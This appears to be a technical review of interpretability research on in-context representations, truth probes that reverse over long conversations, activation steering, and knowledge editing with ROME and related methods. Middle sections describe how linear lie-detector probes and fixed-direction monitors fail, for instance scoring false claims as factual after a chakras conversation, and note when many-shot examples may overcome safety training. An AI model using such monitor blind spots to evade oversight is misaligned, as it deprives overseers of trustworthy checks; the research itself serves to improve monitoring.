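Accuracy on longer steps fits this worry. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B were always right about the next day in the new order, but over one to six steps they were right only 57 and 44 per cent of the time, respectively, when they had to answer immediately. When the prompt made them work through the order one step at a time, accuracy rose to 100 and 99 per cent. Evidently, a well-formed ring at the last token does not enable a model to move several places around it without working through the places in between.

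The result of a second patching test is harder to explain as the model copying the next item. David and Fomin replaced the activation at the number of steps, for instance replacing the activation for a 2 with the one for a 4. Gemma-31B's answer changed to the day that matched the new number every time, although they included only questions that the model could already answer for both numbers.

The patches worked less reliably in smaller models. In Gemma-E2B, replacing the day worked in up to 90 per cent of cases under the new order but never under the natural one. Only Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B passed both versions of the test at a layer where the effect was specific to the day's own token.

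### Random walks and copying

In an earlier experiment, the model's stored order of the week was harder to override. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid. Without stating a rule, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk, in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. The model learned to predict valid next words. After enough steps, the average activations of the words, plotted along their two main directions of variation, formed the grid.

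When the prompt placed the weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's activations still showed the natural week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. But the model learned to predict the next day correctly in the new order, so the stored order remained in the activations without controlling the answers.

The two studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain why their results disagree. David and Fomin stated the order outright, while Park and colleagues left the model to infer it from examples. Park and colleagues read the activations at the day tokens, where David and Fomin still found the natural order, and used Llama-3.1-8B, which also failed David and Fomin's test. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

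The random-walk results also have a simpler explanation, an induction circuit, which requires no map. This circuit is a pair of attention heads that copies what followed a token earlier. One head passes each token's identity to the position after it. When "apple" comes up again, the second head finds the earlier position that came after "apple" and predicts the word there, perhaps "bird". Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this copying always gives a valid answer.

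The first head could produce the plots as a side effect, because it mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Suppose seven unrelated words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and we add to each vector the average of its two neighbours. The cosine similarity becomes 2/3 for neighbours, 1/6 at two steps and 0 at three. Mixing alone would therefore give a perfect RSA score of +1.

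Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the geometry is only a side effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the three directions that contained most of the grid lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the 32 strongest "copy heads", which apparently pass on the previous token, lowered the probability to 28 per cent, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20, close to the chance level of 18.8. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads do the task. But the same directions also help distinguish the words from one another, and a copying circuit needs that information too.

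Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model uses both copying and a representation of the overall structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in separate directions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. They then took the activation at the last token of a grid prompt and put it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this raised the scores of that word's grid neighbours, including ones that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt.

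That patch does not rule out copying, because the grid prompt contained many of those pairs and a late activation may just contain the word the model was about to predict. They also expected neighbouring words to move closer together as the context grew, which would lower a quantity called normalised Dirichlet energy, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence against pure copying. In its version of the task, the walk takes place on a hidden grid, and each location produces one of four words at random. The experimenters kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring locations out of the prompt. The model still scored those words above words from non-neighbouring locations. It could not have copied pairs that were not in the prompt, though a looser kind of copying, which treats words with similar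 surroundings as interchangeable, might produce the same result.

Mixing could also affect David and Fomin's experiment, since their lists put neighbouring days side by side. They tested this with the first and last days of the list. In Gemma-31B, these two were 2.09 times as far apart as typical neighbours when the prompt gave only the list. The ratio fell to 1.09 when the prompt stated that one follows the other, but was 2.19 when it named them together without relating them, so being close together in the text was not enough to reduce the distance. The effect was weaker in Qwen-27B, where the ratios were 1.96 for the list alone, 1.36 with the days related and 1.84 with them only named together.

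### Looked up or built

A prompt can turn the days of the week into a tree, which should not be possible if a model could only look up a stored ring. David and Fomin declared a hierarchy in the prompt, with some days as the parents of others. The activations then grouped the days by their depth in the hierarchy, with RSA scores of +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Qwen-27B, and the ring was gone from the last token.

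They also built trees from everyday nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no stored hierarchy. Scores for depth were about +0.9 in small trees, and +0.73 and +0.63 in trees of 31 words. Shuffling the statements so that siblings no longer appeared together barely changed the scores. The result is only loosely a tree, since words at the same depth cluster together and parents are farthest from their own children. Still, the model must have computed these levels from the prompt.

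For the days, a model might build the new arrangement from nothing, as it does for the nouns, or it might rearrange the stored ring. David and Fomin leave this open because both would look the same at the last token. In either case the prompt changes only activations, and the weights still produce the natural order of the week for any prompt that does not redefine it. To distinguish the two, one could damage the stored ring and see whether a declared order still forms as readily on the days as on arbitrary nouns.

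## A conversation that reverses which answers register as factual

Several research teams have trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and some propose using them as lie detectors. Such a probe applies a fixed direction to activations that depend on all the earlier text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tracked one in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. By the end of some conversations, it scored false answers on the topic under discussion as factual and true ones as non-factual, although the model's weights had not changed, as with the reordered weekdays.

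### A probe for factual answers

The experiment used yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

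The researchers ran each question through Gemma 3 27B, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "No". They recorded the residual stream at the answer word and trained a logistic regression on the generic questions. For a question q and answer a, this probe gives a score φ(q, a), which is higher the more factual the answer appears. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over the questions,

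where a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores trade places, it adds −5. Anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the order of the answers has reversed.

### Opposite day

In a warm-up test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Scripted replies then answered two questions wrongly, saying for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on new science questions shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end of the scripted replies. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

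Lampinen and colleagues first trained the probe on questions with no earlier text, where the factual answer is usually also the one the model would give, so the probe may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the factual one. To separate the two, they retrained it with opposite-day versions of the generic questions included, still labelled by the real facts. The main results below come from this more robust probe.

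### Two conversations

They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the chatbot was conscious. In the other, which a language model had written, the chatbot explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed similarly. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

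| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because the "correct" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The generic scores stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe could still read generic questions after the conversations, but that choice does not explain why the topic questions reversed. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could read factuality, and continued through the later layers.

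A 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker effect, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so it could not be used to test the main result. The study covers only a handful of conversations because each needs its own set of questions.

### Scripts, arguments and stories

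The probe reversed on a replayed script of the consciousness conversation that Gemma had not written. It reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could.

Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. The scores hardly moved when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

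In another script, two language models argued over whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The topic margin partly recovered but did not rise above zero. The margin for generic questions also fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly, so the probe's scores can change without a matching change in the answers.

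### Altered beliefs or a role

A new conversation starts from the original scores because the weights have not changed. It is unclear what the model computes during the chakras conversation. It may still work out the factual answer while the probe follows the answer that suits the model's current role, or the conversation may have changed the model's own estimate of what is true.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. Their best evidence for it is the two-sided argument, since a settled change of belief should not reverse every time the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, because a story does not make the model speak as one of its characters.

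Experiments with personas support the same conclusion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used either a system prompt or example answers to have Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A truth probe scored the falsehoods the figure would have believed slightly higher, but still well below the range for true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested statements in the model's turn, but moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference.

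In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also used. They gave it personas that contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, and supplied both a true and a false answer under each persona. They trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions where an instruction demanded the wrong answer. It reached an average AUROC of 0.900, where 0.5 is chance. The personas closest to the chakras conversation were an astrologer, at 0.999, and a life coach who teaches "quantum manifestation", at 0.843. The probe could therefore still read information about the facts while Gemma played believers in similar ideas.

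These results do not settle what happened in the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on demands for wrong answers, and it still reversed. The two experiments differ in context length, the questions and the token at which the probe reads the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Running their probe through the chakras conversation would show whether the factual answer is still readable there.

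Some evidence also suggests that context changes the model's estimate of truth. The reversal in the middle layers counts against the simple idea that the model first registers the fact and switches to its role only near the output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested pairs of sentences such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". They moved the activation of the first sentence along a truth direction to see whether the second sentence's position on that direction would change. Their results suggest that models use these directions to draw inferences from the text in their context. If so, a probe along such a direction would measure what is true given the context, which here includes a long conversation about chakras. But unrelated first sentences often shifted the scores too, so the probes measure this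 imperfectly.

Both explanations could be partly right if a model represents truth along more than one direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional. The probes transferred well between these kinds but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well in all of these cases, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. Similarly, a reversal along Lampinen and colleagues' direction doesn't rule out another direction along which the facts did not reverse.

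### Monitors with a fixed direction

Near the end of the chakras conversation, a monitor that interrupts whenever the probe scores an answer as non-factual would tend to allow false claims and interrupt corrections. Testing the monitor on general science questions at that point would not reveal the fault, because the probe still scores answers to those questions correctly.

Probes also fail for simpler reasons. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". On a set of such questions, an honesty probe based on a method by Zou and colleagues scored every wrong answer in the right format above every correct answer in the wrong format. This probe had reached 0.982 on Gemma 3 when an ordinary assistant gave the true answers and a persona gave the false ones, but it fell to 0.201 when the same persona gave both. It had apparently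 learned to detect compliance, which usually accompanies honesty in a model trained to be honest.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads and where the lie appears. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probes got nearly every negated sentence backwards, but they worked on these sentences in the middle layers. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements work well on short conversations that end in a lie, but less well when the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed closing request to think about truths and lies improved the results.

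More varied training data helps only with the confusions that the designers have thought of. One detector reads the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, it scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but only 0.171 on true and false answers under a shared persona.

Since the stored facts remain in the weights, a monitor could copy a claim into an empty prompt and read the probe there. This would avoid the influence of the conversation but would require an extra run. It would not work for claims that depend on something the user said earlier.

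### Steering after a conversation

A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. The factuality probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, which is too late to influence it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore used generic questions to find a separate direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether "yes" was correct. Steering along it in an empty prompt pushed Gemma towards "yes" on questions about both chakras and consciousness. After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no" on the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed towards "yes", so steering that works in one long context may not have the same effect in another.

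Ying and colleagues also found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made their model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that works best for monitoring may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

### Steering and examples as two additions

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and in-context examples both change how strongly a model favours some concept, such as a persona. They start from Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

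log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here o is the odds p/(1 − p) that the model gives the persona's answer, m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log of the prior odds, which come from training. The constants a and γ measure how strongly steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues estimate all four constants from the model's behaviour.

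The steering term depends on the assumption that the model represents the concept along a direction d. Adding m·d to the activation then raises a linear readout of the concept by an amount proportional to m, regardless of the prompt. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, while the examples in the prompt supply the evidence.

Setting log o to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

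N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For an invented case with a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities for the persona's answer:

| Examples | No steering | Steering with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

Steering lowers the crossover point from 36 examples to 16. It adds 2 to the log odds in every row, which raises the probability by only 10 percentage points in the first and last rows but by 38 in the middle two. Near the crossover, a little more steering or a few more examples can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly. This could help predict when a long series of examples will overcome a model's safety training.

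Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They asked whether the model would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 answers that fitted the persona. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97, and 0.91 and 0.97 in two other models of similar size. The formula also did well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.98) and on a task with swapped sentiment labels (0.96), but somewhat less well on personas the model already favoured (0.87).

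The formula fits impressively well with only four constants, but this does not show that the model performs Bayesian inference. The formula is equivalent to a logistic regression on m and N^(1−α), and any process that adds the two effects in log odds would match it. Behaviour alone also can't show that steering changes the prior, since adding the same amount to the evidence would produce identical answers. The formula fails for very strong steering, when the probabilities drift towards one half. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

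### Whether the effects can be additive if steering reverses

Under additivity, the effect of steering on the probability can vary with context, as in the table above, but it cannot change sign. If a is positive, more steering always makes the persona's answer more likely. The reversal after the chakras conversation therefore contradicts the formula, if the formula is meant to cover every direction and every context.

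More generally, a small steering vector v changes the log odds by approximately m(g·v), where g is the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation. The later layers are nonlinear, so g depends on the prompt. Additivity requires g·v to be the same in every context, which is what we assume when we treat a as a constant. That assumption seems to have been nearly true for Bigelow and colleagues' personas, but g·v must have changed sign in the chakras conversation.

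This is plausible because the experiments differed. Bigelow and colleagues steered towards the same persona that their examples demonstrated, and they kept the question format fixed. Lampinen and colleagues steered towards "yes" with a direction derived from generic questions, then used it after a conversation on a different subject. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, so they could have missed individual questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

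Their own results suggest that context changes the relevant direction. When they calculated a steering vector from prompts that already included an example, it pointed in a noticeably different direction from the one calculated without examples, and it had a weaker effect when both vectors had the same length.

The two-sided argument is hard to explain with accumulating evidence alone. If every message added evidence about whether the model is conscious, the two sides would tend to cancel out and the swings would shrink relative to the total. Instead, the scores followed whichever role Gemma was playing. The Bayesian account could explain this if the concept were the current speaker's opinion, but then the number of examples would no longer be enough to predict the model's answers. A more direct test would be to estimate a separately after each turn and check whether it stays constant.

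## Editing a single fact in the weights

The chakras conversation changed Gemma's answers only while it stayed in the prompt. Knowledge editing is meant to change one answer in every conversation, for instance by making a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), was based on a theory about where models store facts. ROME reliably makes the model give the new answer, but later experiments have cast doubt on the theory and on whether the edit removes the old fact.

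### Feed-forward layers as memories

An MLP computes W₂ g(W₁x). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues call each row of W₁ a key and the matching column of W₂ its value. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in these passages for every key. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while many keys in the upper layers responded to a topic, such as television shows.

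The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues identified the word each value favoured most and checked whether it came next in the passage that most strongly triggered its paired key. In the upper layers, the words matched for up to 3.5 per cent of key-value pairs, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but in the lower layers they almost never matched. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its individual values ranked first. So even on this theory, a fact need not correspond to a single key and value.

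### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that supply a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store all the activations. In the second run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one activation from the first run and let the model compute the rest. The indirect effect of that activation is

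IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for an attention output.

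Meng and colleagues repeated the test with the MLPs at that token frozen in their noisy state, because a restored activation might help simply by restoring the subject's identity, which the noise had hidden. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The MLPs in between evidently turn the subject's identity into something that later layers need for the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention then copies them to the end of the prompt.

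### How ROME writes "krypton"

ROME changes the second MLP matrix, W₂ (written W below), in one middle layer. Meng and colleagues call the whole vector k = g(W₁x) that enters W at the last token of "Marie Curie" the key, and the whole output Wk the value.

The edit takes three steps. Meng and colleagues first average k over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name, so that the key does not depend on one context. They then search for a vector v that makes the model say "krypton" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Marie Curie is a". Finally, they choose a new matrix W' that satisfies

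W'k = v.

Many matrices do. The smallest change that works is (v − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖², which has the same form as the update that replaces a prompt. ROME instead picks the change that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. It collects keys kᵢ from Wikipedia text, computes C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and minimises Σ‖ΔW kᵢ‖² subject to the constraint. At the minimum ΔW C = λkᵀ for some column vector λ, and so

W' = W + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

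In a small example, Marie Curie's key is (1, 0) and Pierre Curie's is (1, 1). The first output number stands for "radium" and the second for "krypton". If W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), it maps both keys to (1, 0), or radium. For these keys, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹k is (1, −1) and λ is (−1, 1). W' then has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

| Key | Original W | Smallest change | ROME's change |
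|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, (1, 0) | radium, (1, 0) | krypton, (0, 1) | krypton, (0, 1) |
| Pierre Curie, (1, 1) | radium, (1, 0) | krypton, (0, 1) | radium, (1, 0) |

The smallest change gives Pierre Curie the wrong discovery as well, because his key overlaps with Marie's. ROME's change leaves his answer alone.

The formula also shows what happens to the old answer inside the edited matrix. Write q for C⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so that qᵀk = 1. Then

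W' = W(I − kqᵀ) + vqᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix. Since (I − kqᵀ)k = 0, W' does not depend on the old output Wk, so nobody can work out Wk from W' alone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the edited matrix as the original plus a rank-one matrix, so anyone who kept the update can still subtract it. The edit also erases the old output for only one vector in one layer. Real prompts produce keys that differ somewhat from the average k, and ROME does not change the other layers.

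On a set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent after. MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once by solving for them together and spreading the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later variant, restricts the update to directions that have no effect on a sample of keys it should preserve.

That protection has limits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, measured how often a model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In four models, this happened more than 97 per cent of the time after 2,000 edits, but only about 48 or 49 per cent of the time after 5,000. One of the four, GPT-J, was back at 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not establish why. In Gemma-2 2B, the rate was only 45 per cent after 2,000 edits. They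 suspect the step that normalises the MLP's output in that model, since it may rescale whatever the edit adds.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. The two layers should match if ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it.

This is less surprising given that the equation W'k = v has a solution in any layer where k is not zero, whether or not that layer ever held the fact. The vector v only has to be one that the later layers will turn into "krypton". A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the original answer came from that layer.

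### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether the old facts survive editing. They trained a mask that sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, zeroed no more than about 10 per cent of the entries, and kept the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

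Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 other edits covering the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other facts. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. The table gives the results on the held-out edits.

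| Method and model | Entries removed | Old answer preferred | Same top word as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask also repaired some of the damage that ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. An edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama, where ROME did little damage, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

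Next, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME computed new edits. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so ROME could not reliably make edits using the other entries. The same test with a random mask of equal size would show how much of this drop comes from blocking these particular entries rather than from damage to the layer.

Holmov and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old one before the edit, and the contributions of later attention layers rose sharply. In Llama, this rise was mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in attention, while later MLPs behaved much as they had in the unedited model. They conclude that an edit works by drawing excess attention to its own signal, which suppresses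 the old fact without overwriting it.

### Testing the case for suppression

Training optimised the mask to restore the old answers, so success on the training edits proves little. GPT-2 XL's edited matrix has about 10 million entries, and an on/off choice for each gives the mask enough capacity to memorise many answers. The held-out edits are better evidence because the training did not include those facts. The mask could still have learned which answers are common for the ten relations.

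Holmov and colleagues therefore tried ten further relations without retraining. GPT-2 XL preferred the old answer in 77 per cent of cases and Llama in 59 per cent. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests on another sample from the same dataset, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer about 78 per cent of the time and the unedited Llama-3.2 3B about 89 per cent. A model with no information about the subject would presumably do so about half the time. By this rough comparison, GPT-2 XL regained almost all of its original preference on the new relations, while Llama regained less than half.

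*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a method that does not give the model the old answers, through training or otherwise. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size, and earlier work had found that edits sit mostly in the largest parts. After 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, deleting those parts made the model's next word agree with the unedited model's in 95 per cent of tested cases, up from 21 per cent.

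Jiang and colleagues then shrank individual entries within the large parts to undo 50 chosen edits while keeping the other 50. In GPT-2 XL, answers on the chosen facts matched the unedited model's in 96 per cent of cases, and answers on the rest still matched the edited model's in 74 per cent. The separation was worse for MEMIT edits in Llama-3 8B, at 59 and 55 per cent. Edits may therefore share the weakness that Holmov and colleagues' mask exploits, but each edit also has a part specific to it.

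These recoveries are consistent with the algebra if the old answer comes from somewhere other than Wk. It could come from the unedited layers, from other token positions, or from the edited layer's response to the part of a real prompt's key that differs from the average. Holmov and colleagues are therefore right that the model as a whole often keeps the old fact, even though ROME overwrites one response in one matrix.

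The evidence for excess attention is weaker. An attention head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ to the stream, so its contribution grows if either the coefficient aᵢⱼ or the vector xⱼ grows. ROME puts an unusually strong signal into xⱼ at the subject's token. Attention would carry a stronger signal to the end of the prompt even if the coefficients stayed the same, and the logit lens measures only the total contribution. However, Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects. To separate the two causes, someone could hold the coefficients at their original values in an edited model and check whether "krypton" is still the top prediction.

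They also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to spread to related facts. But a complete overwrite could fail in the same way. If a model answers "Who discovered radium?" from the key for "radium", completely replacing the value for "Marie Curie" would not change that answer.

### One fact in several places

Editing methods usually treat a fact as one entry that the model uses for every question about it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* by following 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats used the same entry, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had learned. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 cases they could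 test, the model failed to do this by the expected checkpoint. They counted a format as learned once the model reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may have occurred because the model still handled the format poorly.

They then looked for the parts of fully trained models that support one fact in one format. For each pair of fact and format, they trained a mask to find attention heads and MLP neurons whose removal would stop the model giving that answer but change little else. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the parts found for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on the target pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 per cent. The parts found for different formats hardly overlapped, even when the training allowed them to.

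This is good evidence that the route to an answer depends on how someone asks, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact several times. Training favoured parts that matter for only one format, and those parts might carry information from a shared store to a particular kind of answer. Elhelo and colleagues note that other parameters may contribute in ways their masks miss.

In both cases, an edit that blocks one route to a fact can leave others open, and reasoning step by step seems to use several of them. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts of the model used for one format cut accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Someone who tests an edit with only one sentence-completion prompt could miss an old answer that returns in another format.

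### Editing a part with a known role

ROME chooses where to write without first finding out what else the matrix does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start by splitting the weights into parts and working out what each part does. They studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and wrote each of its 24 attention and MLP matrices as a sum of rank-one parts,

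W ≈ Σ u r ᵀ.

Each part has a read direction r, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a write direction u, which determines what it adds to the output. Training favours a split in which few parts matter for any one input. It also requires the output to stay roughly the same when the experimenters remove any combination of the other parts, including combinations chosen to disrupt it most. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token.

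The split makes it possible to separate what the weights fix from what a prompt adds within an attention score. The score between positions i and j is a sum over pairs, each consisting of one part from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. With read directions r and r', a pair contributes

(xᵢ·r) s (r'·xⱼ).

The number s comes from the two write directions and depends on the head and the distance between the tokens. The static measure of interaction is s, rescaled so that different pairs are comparable and with its sign adjusted for the activations that the parts usually receive. Apart from that sign, it depends only on the weights. The data-dependent measure is the product of s and the two matches for a particular prompt. If s is 2 and the matches are 3 and 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either match is zero, the pair adds nothing, although s is the same.

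Bushnaq and colleagues used both measures to explain how the model attends to the previous token. One pair in the second layer had a high static strength at short distances across several heads, and both its parts were active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing most other query parts had little effect.

They then edited a part by hand. It responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and has little or no activity when the same character appears elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. Like ROME's edit, this is a rank-one update,

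W' = W + (u' − u)rᵀ,

but the row rᵀ is a direction that the model already used for this purpose, and the edit deletes the part's old output u.

The hand edit worked, but a LoRA update trained on 947 examples achieved the same goal with fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in other text. A LoRA update trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that hand edits may be most useful when examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the change.

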